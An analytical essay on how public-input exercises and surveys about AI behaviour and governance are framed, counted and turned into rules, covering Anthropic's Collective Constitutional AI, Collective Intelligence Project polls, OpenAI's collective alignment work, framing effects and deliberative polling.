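A public-input exercise is an organised attempt to collect the public's views on how AI should behave or be governed. Some AI developers have asked the public about rules for their own products. They can change those rules whenever they like, whereas campaigners for a weapons treaty depend on governments to act on their polls. Like a poll, a public-input exercise starts with a question that somebody has to write. If the aim is to change a model's behaviour, the organisers must also turn the answers into rules.

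Three exercises show how this works:

- In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, asked 1,002 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Its partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to help govern technology. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic trained a model on the result.
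- In June 2023 the project ran an exercise for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In it, 1,000 Americans completed a sentence about making AI safe and voted on possible endings. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) gives the results.
- In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked answers that a chatbot might give. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares their rankings with the Model Spec, the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave.

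### The question and the examples

Participants in Anthropic's exercise read that it would produce rules for training a chatbot and that the researchers wanted their AI to follow the public's values. They then proposed principles for the chatbot's behaviour. The instructions presupposed that the company would build the chatbot and that written principles were a good way to govern it.

The exercise for OpenAI opened with "When it comes to making AI safe for the public", and participants continued from "I want to make sure". People who think AI is already safe enough, or who want no AI at all, have no natural way to finish this sentence. One participant nevertheless wrote that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The Collective Intelligence Project removed this response as something it could not act on. That rule suited the exercise's purpose of finding risks that researchers could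 test models for, but it means the results are not evidence that the public wants companies to go on developing AI.

Huang and colleagues also removed proposals that training could not carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". After they had also deleted duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, 275 of the 1,127 statements remained.

The organisers of both 2023 exercises wrote "seed statements" so that the first participants had something to vote on. Anthropic's exercise had 21, seven of them based on principles the company was already using. One was "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", and another was that the AI should protect free speech. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because participants added so many statements of their own. Yet in pilots without seeds, participants were often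 confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise, so the examples clearly affected what people wrote. Participants also had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one, which probably led most people to write statements of the same kind.

In the exercise for OpenAI, the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements. The five most popular all came from participants, but the organisers' statements could have more influence on the category averages. The Collective Intelligence Project sorted the statements into 15 categories and concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, because "oversight", "understanding" and "governance" had the highest average scores. But "oversight" and "understanding" contained only five statements each. One statement that scored 20 points below the other four would lower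 such an average by 4 points, so a single clumsily worded statement could change the order of the categories.

In 2025, OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers, but it used no seed statements. For each prompt, participants saw three answers meant to cover different opinions on how best to respond, plus one from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could explain their rankings and write their own criteria, but they could rank only these four answers, so one came first even if a participant found all four unacceptable.

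### Three ways of counting agreement

Anthropic's participants voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on each statement. Software then divided them into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

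If 85% of one group and 86% of the other agree, the score is 0.85 × 0.86, or 0.73. If 99% and 70% agree, average agreement is about the same but the score is only 0.69. This protects a minority from principles that only the majority wants. The formula also counts a "Pass / Unsure" vote the same as a "Disagree", since neither is agreement.

The lowest score to make the final list was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% agreement in both groups. Huang and colleagues counted 95 ideas in the principles Anthropic was using for Claude, then added the public's statements, highest-scoring first, until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted lists of similar length so that training would work and they could compare the two models fairly. The cut-off therefore depended on the length of Anthropic's list, not on a view about how much agreement is enough. If Anthropic's list had contained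 50 ideas, the public's list would have left out many principles that large majorities of both groups supported.

If 95% of one group and 40% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.38, far below the cut-off. The final list therefore leaves out the questions on which the groups were most divided, although a chatbot still has to respond when a user raises one.

Participants mostly agreed with one another. On a typical statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were about 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI "could potentially transcend partisan divides", but the statements may simply have been easy to agree with. Few people of any party would vote against the seed statement "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", for example.

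In the exercise for OpenAI, participants saw two statements at a time and voted for the one they preferred. The software ranked statements by their wins and losses. This ranking can't show whether people support a statement, since a statement may win mainly because people dislike the others more.

The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people "categorically reject" a "Wild West" in AI. The second-highest-ranked statement called for sufficient regulation, while the lowest called for dropping regulations and to "just let it run wild". Few supporters of light regulation would describe their view that way. The project treats the second-lowest statement as similar, but it called for AI to have the same freedom of speech as people, which seems to be about what chatbots may say, not how governments should regulate companies. Participants probably did want some regulation, since worries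 about overbearing regulation came last of the 15 categories by a wide margin, but the votes don't measure how much regulation they wanted.

In 2025 OpenAI compared people's rankings of four answers with its Model Spec. Because the Model Spec contains no rankings, OpenAI had a reasoning model apply it to rank the same answers, and this model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement pair by pair, a random ranking would have agreed about half the time, so the 80% should be judged against 50%.

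OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings may therefore have matched people's preferences partly because of that training. Participants never read the Spec, so OpenAI's summary that they "largely agree with the Spec" is too strong.

### Turning answers into rules

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, trains a model with a list of principles called a constitution. Each principle is an instruction for choosing between possible answers, so Huang and colleagues had to reword the public's statements. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A person who voted for the original statement may have wanted only a minimum of respect, such as not insulting users, but the reworded principle favors as much respect as possible. The model could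 therefore choose a flattering answer over a blunt but useful one.

The researchers also merged similar statements. For example, they combined a request for "thoughtful and truthful answers" with a request for information "in an honest manner". The new statement, which nobody had voted on, called for "the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner", although neither original contained the word "most". Three people merged the statements independently and settled their differences by discussion, which limits the influence of any one person's reading.

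All principles entered the constitution with equal weight, regardless of how many people supported them. Participants judged each statement separately, so they never said what the chatbot should do if honesty and respect conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge leaving such conflicts to the model.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version placed more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas of a standard test and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. People who compared the models' answers slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, a difference that was barely statistically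 significant.

The rules therefore seem to have affected the model's behaviour. But Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether a model followed its principles, so the lower bias does not prove that the chatbot behaved as participants had asked.

The top statement in the 2023 exercise for OpenAI combined two wishes, that people should fully understand AI models and that they should not rely too much on something they don't understand. The Collective Intelligence Project used it to recommend both better public information and tests for overreliance, but it is unclear from the votes which half people supported. Six participants explained their concerns at a meeting with OpenAI. One said they used ChatGPT daily and feared losing the ability to think critically, just as people with GPS no longer memorise routes. OpenAI had promised only to take part, consider the findings and respond,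 and the exercise did not lead directly to a rule for a model. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough testing and listed related work it had already begun.

In 2025 OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements with the Spec into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the ranking model's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they agreed with the final proposals from either method.

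OpenAI distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended but the text was unclear. After an internal review, it adopted some proposals, postponed some, and declined others because of its principles or practical difficulties. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

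OpenAI gives two examples of what individual rankings can miss. A participant might like one persuasive political answer without considering the effect of someone using a chatbot to target millions of voters. Another might approve of erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional dependence. These are good reasons not to adopt every popular change. However, OpenAI cites participants' lack of wider context as a reason for caution about their preferences, when it had chosen to show them single conversations.

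### Who should decide, according to Global Dialogues

These three exercises were about how AI should behave and what risks it poses. In Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project has also asked how much AI should decide. Each round has about 1,000 participants from many countries, who answer questions online and vote on one another's explanations. In Round 9, held in 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. The table follows the project's own paraphrases of its questions:

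| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than elected representatives? | Agree | 36.6% |
| How would you most like community decisions handled? | An AI helps you understand the issues and you decide | 49.7% |
| | A human decides on your behalf | 8.4% |
| | An AI decides on your behalf | 3.7% |
| If AI decided more accurately than humans, should it set a criminal sentence? | Never | 70.6% |
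| If AI decided more accurately than humans, should it decide the rules everyone lives under? | Never | 65.8% |
| Would you prefer an AI that quickly applies existing rules to a longer in-person meeting? | Prefer the AI | 33.0% |

Believing that AI could make better decisions than politicians is different from wanting it to make them. Even if everyone who chose an AI decision-maker also agreed with the first statement, at least 32.9% of participants agreed with it but did not choose an AI to decide, which is nine in ten of those who agreed. A newspaper could use the first result to report that over a third of people think AI could do better than politicians, or the fourth to report that hardly anyone wants AI to decide.

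The project did not randomly assign people to two wordings of one question, so the 33-point gap is not a measured framing effect. The first question is about what AI could do and compares it with politicians. The second is about what people want, and one of its options is making the decision themselves with help from AI. The second question also requires people to choose one way of handling decisions over the others, whereas they can agree with the statement in the first without giving anything up.

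Only 12.1% of respondents wanted anyone, human or AI, to decide for them. About three in ten of this group chose the AI, which is 3.7% of all respondents. That proportion is close to the 36.6% of all respondents who thought AI could do better than their representatives, though the group has only about 130 people, who may be unlike the rest, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Still, much of the resistance seems to be to giving up the decision at all, and the 3.7% does not show that people especially dislike being governed by AI.

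The last row of the table fits poorly with the project's conclusion that people reject "democratic surrender" and want "democratic empowerment". Surrender here means that AI decides or speaks for people, and empowerment means that AI helps them decide. The project counts the 33.0% as support for empowerment, but an AI that applies rules and reaches an answer seems to be making a decision. About nine times as many people preferred this option as chose an AI to decide on their behalf. "Applying existing rules" sounds like routine administration, and the alternative was a longer meeting. A welfare office could say that the same system "decides your claim" or "applies the existing rules to your claim", and the second description might get far more support.

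The questions about sentences and rules asked people to assume that AI decided more accurately than humans. If participants accepted this, fear of mistakes can't explain why most said "never". Many agreed that humans should decide because "we humans are the ones affected". The project calls this one of the most broadly endorsed explanations because at least 45% of every demographic group agreed with it. This threshold is much lower than the one Huang and colleagues settled on, and it does not require a majority in any group.

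### One result, several descriptions

Some people already believed before 2026 that AI could decide better than politicians. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* (Slachmuijlder, 2025) puts the share at 38% in Round 4, and the Collective Intelligence Project reported the same share for Round 6, held in August 2025. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, gives 37%. These figures show neither a rise nor a fall, because with about 1,000 people in a round, even a random sample would have a margin of error of around 3 points.

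The project's descriptions of this result vary more than the result itself. The post on Round 6 describes a finding that "has held steady", while the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes slightly more agreement each round between March and August 2025. It also states that "the global public consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions than their government representatives, although fewer than four in ten agreed in the rounds above. Some posts refer to "elected" representatives and others to "government" representatives. People may rate members of parliament and civil servants differently, so this comparator needs exact wording too.

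A figure on trust seems to have changed meaning between reports. Slachmuijlder writes that 58% of participants in Round 4 trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which summarizes the 2025 rounds, reports that 58% trust chatbots "more than elected representatives". If this is the same 58%, the summary presents a rating of chatbots as a comparison with officials. The two separate ratings show only that between 30% and 58% trusted their chatbot but not officials. The share would be 30% if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, and 58% if nobody trusted both.

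*How the World Lives with AI* calls the project's participants "a representative sample of the globe", but in its post on Round 9, the Collective Intelligence Project warns that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. It recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and 67% were under 35. They were also more urban and more digitally engaged than the general population. The 36.6% is therefore better read as a result for this sample than as an estimate for the world's population.

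### AI agents that ask for permission

In Round 6, the Collective Intelligence Project asked how AI agents that act for their users should behave in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising family logistics. About eight in ten people preferred agents that ask before acting, even if this made them slower. Among people who used AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI made a mistake.

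These answers suggest that people want to approve important actions, but the question made approval look like a minor inconvenience, since waiting a little longer is better than making a wrong payment. Being interrupted 40 times a day is a different kind of burden, and people who approve that many requests may stop reading them. When Wheeler and colleagues let people describe in their own words how an agent should do everyday tasks, few mentioned approval. The Round 6 question described permission-seeking and concerned riskier tasks, and both differences probably raised the figure.

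The project passed its findings to a forum on AI agents that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab had convened with companies including Meta and PayPal. A company designing an agent would find it more useful to know how many people want to approve each kind of action, because it can't use a single figure for high-stakes settings to decide whether the agent should ask before a $5 payment or only before a $500 one.

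### Preferences in people's own words

Researchers can let people answer in their own words instead of supplying seed statements and ready-made answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 free-text answers from PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries. The question began, "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave". It asked for two to five sentences on the characteristics people wanted and invited them to name behaviour they did not want.

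Truthfulness was by far the most common request, in 49% of answers. No other value appeared as a request in more than 23%. Some values divided people:

| Topic | Share who mentioned it | Of these, in favour | Of these, mixed | Of these, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that behaves like a human | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails on what AI may say | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

Among people who asked for the truth, some wanted expert consensus, others wanted every side of an issue, and a few wanted facts even if they were unpopular. When people complained about bias, some meant a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others a "woke/liberal" one. Anthropic's participants produced a constitution under which the model should be "as unbiased and objective as possible". People with opposite complaints could all have voted for that principle, so high agreement on a principle may hide disagreement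 about what the chatbot should say.

Many people also attached conditions, as in the request that an AI never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale are right that developers can't learn about such exceptions from the comparisons commonly used to train AI models, in which people only say which of two answers they prefer. They also argue that models still make things up because training methods fail to identify what people want. This is less convincing, since a company may know that its users want accurate answers and still not know how to provide them.

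Open-ended questions also frame the topic. The PRISM question gave "professional assistance vs. storytelling" as an example of different contexts, and people who wanted different behaviour in different settings often mentioned these two. Answers averaged 40 words, and the typical participant spent 13 minutes on a survey of about 20 questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore call the answers "top of mind" preferences, much like the considerations in Zaller and Feldman's model. The 51% who did not mention truthfulness presumably still don't want a chatbot to lie to them.

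The researchers then sorted the answers into categories, whose wording can also affect how people read the results. They adapted an existing list of human values, which uses the label "National Security Family" for keeping people free from danger. They applied this label to 21% of answers, including requests that AI not help people harm themselves. Anyone who saw only the label could mistakenly report that a fifth of people want AI to protect national security.

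A second coder independently sorted a tenth of the answers. The two coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They differed over categories such as "Helpful" and "Customisation", so the smaller percentages depend a good deal on who did the sorting.

### AI agents as representatives

Another alternative is to have an AI agent interview each person and then argue for their views. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. The agents discuss a policy with one another, and a separate AI writes and revises the draft. Anthis and colleagues hope such agents could represent people in many more discussions than they have time to attend, including technical or confidential ones.

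The researchers first let agents draft general policy statements on behalf of 1,000 groups of simulated people. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers then switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, in which each group had to divide a budget between four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. The simulated people may have been too easily satisfied, but the result supports the suspicion that the public's votes on Anthropic's principles showed so little conflict partly because the principles were general.

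In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of helping to set such a budget and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10:

| Method | What the person did | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Representation | Gave an interview, then an agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the policy | 6.1 |

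Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. On the questionnaire behind this figure, representation scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI, and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The same calculation gives 58% for the ratings in the table, also in standard deviations, and 40% for ratings that people gave during the discussions. For the fairness of the procedure, the figure was 82%. People liked representation better than the single AI on every measure, but the size of the benefit depends on the question used to measure satisfaction.

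Each participant in the "direct discussion" was the only human among AI agents, although the term may also suggest a meeting of citizens. Some found it hard to keep up with the agents. Opinions split evenly when the researchers asked people to compare representation with a discussion among humans, which nobody had tried in the experiment.

These results look much more favourable than those of Round 9, in which 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments and 9.5% would be comfortable with one attending a meeting in their place. But participants in the experiment had seen their agent at work, and the budget they set had no consequences for them. Someone could be satisfied with an agent in a trial and still refuse to send it to a meeting about their child's school.

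The agents bring new framing of their own. In 5,947 further discussions between agents for simulated people, Anthis and colleagues randomly varied how the agents behaved. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the represented person wanted:

match = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences of 15, 5, 5 and 15 add up to 40, so the match is 80. Agents told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers achieved a closer match. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than four other companies' models. Telling agents to use logical argument instead of personal stories made no detectable difference.

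In the experiment with humans, 80% of participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how many turns each agent has to speak, but they have not tested whether this would make influence more equal. If a welfare office consulted claimants through such agents, two people with the same views could have unequal influence on its rules because one had told their agent to write longer messages.

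## When a framed answer can count as a mandate

A welfare office that lets an AI system decide benefit claims may say that the public wanted it to. This is a mandate claim, meaning a claim that the public has authorised a rule, a design or a delegation of decisions. Suppose 60% of people say yes to the system when told it makes fewer mistakes than officials, but only 30% do when the question doesn't mention mistakes. The office could cite the first figure and the officials' union could cite the second.

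Political scientists have explained such changes in three ways. People may have had no opinion to measure. They may have had a conditional opinion, such as "yes, if it makes fewer mistakes than a human". Or they may form their opinions during political arguments, in which competing frames are normal. How the office may use the 60% depends on which explanation is right.

### Attitudes without preferences

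Bartels (2003), in *Is "Popular Rule" Possible?*, argues that "citizens have attitudes but not preferences". Someone may distrust machines and also resent waiting two months for a decision. Both are real attitudes. A preference would be a definite view on whether the office should use an AI system to make that decision, and any fair question would bring it out. Bartels thinks most people have no such view on most policies, so the question's wording determines which of their attitudes they draw on to answer.

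The best evidence comes from comparing questions that mean nearly the same thing. In the mid-1980s, the General Social Survey asked random groups of Americans about government spending, using different wordings. When asked about "welfare", 20% to 25% said the country spent too little, compared with 63% to 65% when asked about "assistance to the poor". In the 1970s, 44% to 48% of respondents would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but about half as many would "forbid" it.

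Question wording can also affect a binding vote. In 1997 the city council of Houston, Texas, asked voters whether to ban affirmative action in city contracts and hiring, and 55% said no. Polls had suggested that voters would approve a ban on discrimination and "preferential treatment", which would have had the same legal effect.

Bartels sees no sensible way to decide which wording reveals the public's true opinion. If he is right, the welfare office can't cite either of its figures as a mandate. Voters could still occasionally reject a proposal or remove a government, which the political scientist William Riker called a popular veto.

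Equivalence frames fit this account well, but they don't always make a result useless. Neither "forbid" nor "not allow" produced a majority for stopping the speech, so a politician who claimed majority support would have been wrong under either wording. The welfare figures are harder to use because they fall on either side of 50%.

Emphasis frames raise another problem. In the Cold War experiment, about twice as many people would admit communist reporters after first considering American reporters in Russia. Bartels suspects that most observers would find the higher figure more legitimate, because people had considered fairness between countries and thought it relevant. But the survey didn't mention other relevant considerations. In a survey on benefit claims, these could include delays, appeals, privacy and officials' jobs, and Bartels knows of no agreed rule for choosing among them.

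### Conditional opinions

Someone who rejects AI decisions in general but accepts a system that outperforms officials may have had the same opinion throughout. According to Druckman, the pessimistic view of framing effects assumes that people who respond to frames rely on arbitrary information and that elites often use frames to manipulate them. A change in answers doesn't show that either assumption is true. In the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, 14% chose the autonomous drone when the risks to civilians were equal and 62% when it was modestly safer. Risk to civilians is a relevant reason to choose one weapon over another.

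On this account, an emphasis frame can reveal the condition on which people would agree. The office may then cite the 60%, but only for a system that makes fewer mistakes than its officials, and it has to keep measuring how often both make mistakes.

Equivalence frames can help check whether people have a settled limit on mistakes. Anyone who does should give the same answer about a system that is "right in 90% of cases" as about one that is "wrong in 10% of cases". A large gap in acceptance between the two wordings would suggest that many people have no settled limit.

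A split-ballot experiment can't prove that individuals hold such conditions, because each person sees only one version. The drone results imply that at least 48% of people would have answered differently in the other group. Some of them may have already cared about civilians, while others may have relied on that detail only because the survey supplied it. Researchers could test this by asking people how many mistakes they would accept and, some weeks later, showing them a system that makes slightly more or fewer mistakes than that limit.

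### Opinions formed in politics

Bartels's account and the conditional one both treat a survey as a search for something people already have. Disch (2011) rejects this assumption in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*. Most people think representatives should respond to what their constituents want, which Disch calls the "bedrock norm". Disch objects that this norm assumes citizens "form and fix their preferences" before they have anything to do with political institutions, as Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022) explains.

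Researchers who accept the norm and then find that preferences depend on context face what Disch calls "the dilemma of democratic competence". Disch blames the researchers' expectations, not the public. On this view, politicians and campaigners help create the opinions they represent by mobilising people around an issue. Disch measures legitimacy by "reflexivity", roughly people's ability to challenge what others claim on their behalf and get a response.

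*The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (Sniderman and Theriault, 2004) criticised framing experiments for showing people only one side of an issue, when in politics they usually hear both. In its experiments, people who saw opposing frames together, such as free speech and public safety in a question about an extremist rally, were more likely to answer in line with principles they already held.

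If this also applies to AI, an early poll on benefit claims measures opinion only at the start of the debate. The office could publish its plan, let claimants' groups, officials and the manufacturer argue about it, and then poll people again. Supporters would say that the system is right in 90% of cases, and opponents would say that it is wrong in 10%. People would hear both, so the difference in acceptance between these equivalence frames should shrink. Emphasis frames would remain, because much political argument is about what matters.

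The weakness of this account is that the two sides may not be equally able to make themselves heard. A company with a large advertising budget could help create an opinion and then cite it as a mandate. Reflexivity protects people against this only if they have the means to object, and claimants waiting for rent money may not.

All three accounts can be true, of different people or of the same person on different questions. The conditional account fits the drone experiment best, because the added fact was a good reason to choose differently. Bartels's account better explains why the share of people choosing an algorithm was 20 percentage points higher when it was the default, since the two decision-makers stayed the same. Opinions about systems that few people have heard of are probably still forming, as Horowitz argued about autonomous weapons.

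### What the margin of error leaves out

The usual margin of error of about 3 points for a poll of 1,000 people comes from this formula, in which a share p of n people say yes:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 1,000 people and a share of 50%, this gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. The formula covers only chance differences between random samples, and it assumes that everyone in every sample gets the same question.

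Suppose a pollster divides 1,000 people at random into four groups and asks each group whether the welfare office should use an AI system. The results are invented:

| Description of the system | People | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Decides benefit claims | 250 | 30% |
| Decides benefit claims and gets 90% of them right | 250 | 48% |
| Decides benefit claims and gets 10% of them wrong | 250 | 38% |
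| Decides benefit claims and makes fewer mistakes than officials | 250 | 60% |

The average is 44%, and the four results differ from it by −14, 4, −6 and 16 points. Squaring these differences, adding them up and dividing by three gives a variance of 168. Some of this would occur even if wording made no difference, because each group contains different people. The formula for sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, gives about 9 for groups of this size when the shares are in percentage points. The rest is the estimated effect of the wording:

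168 (total) − 9 (sampling) = 159 (wording)

The square roots of these variances are standard deviations, which are easier to interpret. Sampling accounts for a typical difference of about 3 points and wording for one of about 12.6. The table shows what would happen if the pollster surveyed more people and the underlying opinions stayed the same:

| People per wording | Margin of error for each result | Standard deviation due to sampling | Standard deviation due to wording |
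|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±6.0 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| 2,500 | ±1.9 | 1.0 | 12.6 |
| 25,000 | ±0.6 | 0.3 | 12.6 |

A larger sample gives more precise estimates of the four results and of the effect of wording, but it doesn't bring the results closer together. With 250 people per group, the 10-point gap between "90% right" and "10% wrong" has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true gap could be close to zero. With 2,500 per group, the margin would be about 3 points.

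Most pollsters use only one wording. If they picked it at random from many wordings like these four, their result would typically differ from the average across all wordings by √(1.6² + 12.6²), or 12.7 points, with 1,000 respondents, and by 12.6 points with a million.

This calculation is too simple because it treats all variation between wordings as error. The gap between "90% right" and "10% wrong" may be error, but the question that compares the system with officials is about a different proposal. The 44% average also depends on which wordings the pollster chose, so it isn't the public's "real" opinion. It would have been higher if the pollster had included two favourable comparisons instead of one.

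A YouGov poll of 20,810 Americans found 69% support for a pause in AI development. Later the same month, Rethink Priorities found 51% support with a different question and sample. This 18-point gap is much larger than the 0.7-point margin of error that YouGov's poll would have if it were a simple random sample, so that margin is a poor guide to how far support could differ in another reasonable poll.

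### Several wordings, with their conditions

A pollster can show how much wording changes the result by testing several versions and reporting the range. In YouGov's follow-up on the pause, support ranged only from 57% to 61% across three versions. This was better evidence that most Americans supported a pause at the time than a single version could give, although Rethink Priorities found a bare majority of 51%.

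However, the range depends on which wordings the pollster tries. An AI company could test three almost identical questions and announce that wording made no difference, or an opponent could add an absurdly worded question to make the range look huge. To prevent this, the pollster could ask supporters and critics of the system to write one version each before the survey begins.

Readers also need to see the questions. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 academic papers containing surveys about AI. Only nine included study materials such as the questionnaire or interview guide, and 38 did not report testing the materials before the main study.

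If people's opinions are conditional, a pollster should report "62% would choose the autonomous drone over the remote-controlled one if it posed a modestly lower risk to civilians" rather than "62% support autonomous drones". This is more accurate, but the number of possible combinations of conditions grows quickly. A benefits system may or may not be more accurate, work faster, offer appeals, explain its decisions and protect private data, which makes 2⁵, or 32, possible systems. If a survey divided 1,000 people evenly among them, about 31 would judge each system, and each result would have a margin of error of almost 18 points. A conjoint experiment can estimate the effect of each feature with fewer people, but a benefits office would still need good evidence about the particular combination it plans to use.

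### Asking for reasons and asking again

The reasons people give for their answers can show which conditions they have in mind, as in Carpenter's survey on autonomous weapons. But people may think of those reasons only after answering, and telling them to reflect may not help much.

Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some people reflected on the issue with a chatbot instructed not to steer them, some reflected without help and some didn't reflect. Discussion quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher after the chatbot sessions than after no reflection, and 0.27 higher than after unassisted reflection, which suggests that unassisted reflection made little difference. An interviewer who asks people to explain themselves might therefore be more useful than an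 empty text box, though Revel measured the quality of later discussion and not whether people's stated reasons were their real ones.

Someone must also summarise the answers. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* warns that an automated summary determines which views remain visible. It recommends that readers be able to trace a summary back to what people wrote, and that the people described in the summary be able to contest it. A welfare office could publish the anonymised answers alongside its summary, provided nobody could identify a claimant from them.

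Another remedy is to interview the same people again, weeks or months later. If most have kept their opinion, they probably didn't make it up on the spot, but if many have changed, the office should hesitate to rely on the first result. Asking twice can itself affect answers, though. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied control groups in two large discussion events. These groups filled in the same questionnaire twice, without receiving information or discussing anything as part of the event, and their opinions still consistently moved closer together.

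Random answers can also look like moderation. Suppose people with no opinion pick a number from 0 to 10 at random in both interviews. Most of those who picked 10 the first time will pick a lower number the second time, and most of those who picked 0 will pick a higher one. The correlation between the first answer and the change is −1/√2, or about −0.71. A researcher could conclude that people with extreme views had become more moderate, even though nobody had a view. This is another reason to compare the changes with those in a control group.

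Outside a laboratory, people also choose what they read between interviews. Fein and Leeper let participants in a repeated framing experiment on health care policy choose their own information, and the results differed dramatically from those of earlier studies in which researchers chose it for them. If the office sent people a leaflet and surveyed them again a month later, it would not learn how opinion develops among people who prefer to read something else.

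### Deliberation

Some researchers go further and bring people together to discuss an issue. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers recruit and survey a sample that resembles the population. Participants read arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small groups and question experts, then fill in the questionnaire again. Organisers aim to estimate what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the issue. On the online platform that Goyal and colleagues studied, groups usually have 5 to 12 members, and software limits each turn to 45 seconds.

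Goyal and colleagues examined whether discussion changes who agrees with whom. They used a measure called Kendall's τ. If two people answer from 0 to 10, and one is more favourable than the other both before and after, the pair has kept its order. Leaving ties aside, the measure is:

τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that reversed it) / all pairs

If 80 of 100 pairs keep their order and 20 reverse it, τ is 0.6. If everyone becomes two points more favourable, τ is 1 because their order hasn't changed.

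The data came from two events run with Meta, one on virtual worlds in 2022 and one on generative AI in 2023. τ was lower among discussion participants than in the control groups on 97% of the questions in the first event and 93% in the second. Disagreement grew on some issues and shrank on others. Goyal and colleagues see the change in order as a sign that participants may have reconsidered their views. This is plausible, but τ would also fall if participants became tired or confused and answered carelessly.

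A third event, with 617 participants, provided transcripts. The more support people expressed for a proposal in a group, the more the group's members moved towards it, including those who said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers gave good reasons, but no stronger when their points were new. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish cause and effect. If group members do influence one another, each group's discussion acts as a frame. In a large event, the effects of these frames partly average out across groups, but this can't happen in an assembly with a single group.

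Bartels doubted that a few days of "democracy camp" could reconcile people's views of "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". Researchers could test this by giving participants different wordings in the final questionnaire. If "90% right" and "10% wrong" got similar support after a discussion but not before it, deliberation would have reduced the framing effect.

### The Stanford forum on AI agents

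In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll on AI agents. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the lab worked with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During deliberation, they became open to the riskier uses with safeguards such as privacy protection or user approval before an agent completed an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing them.

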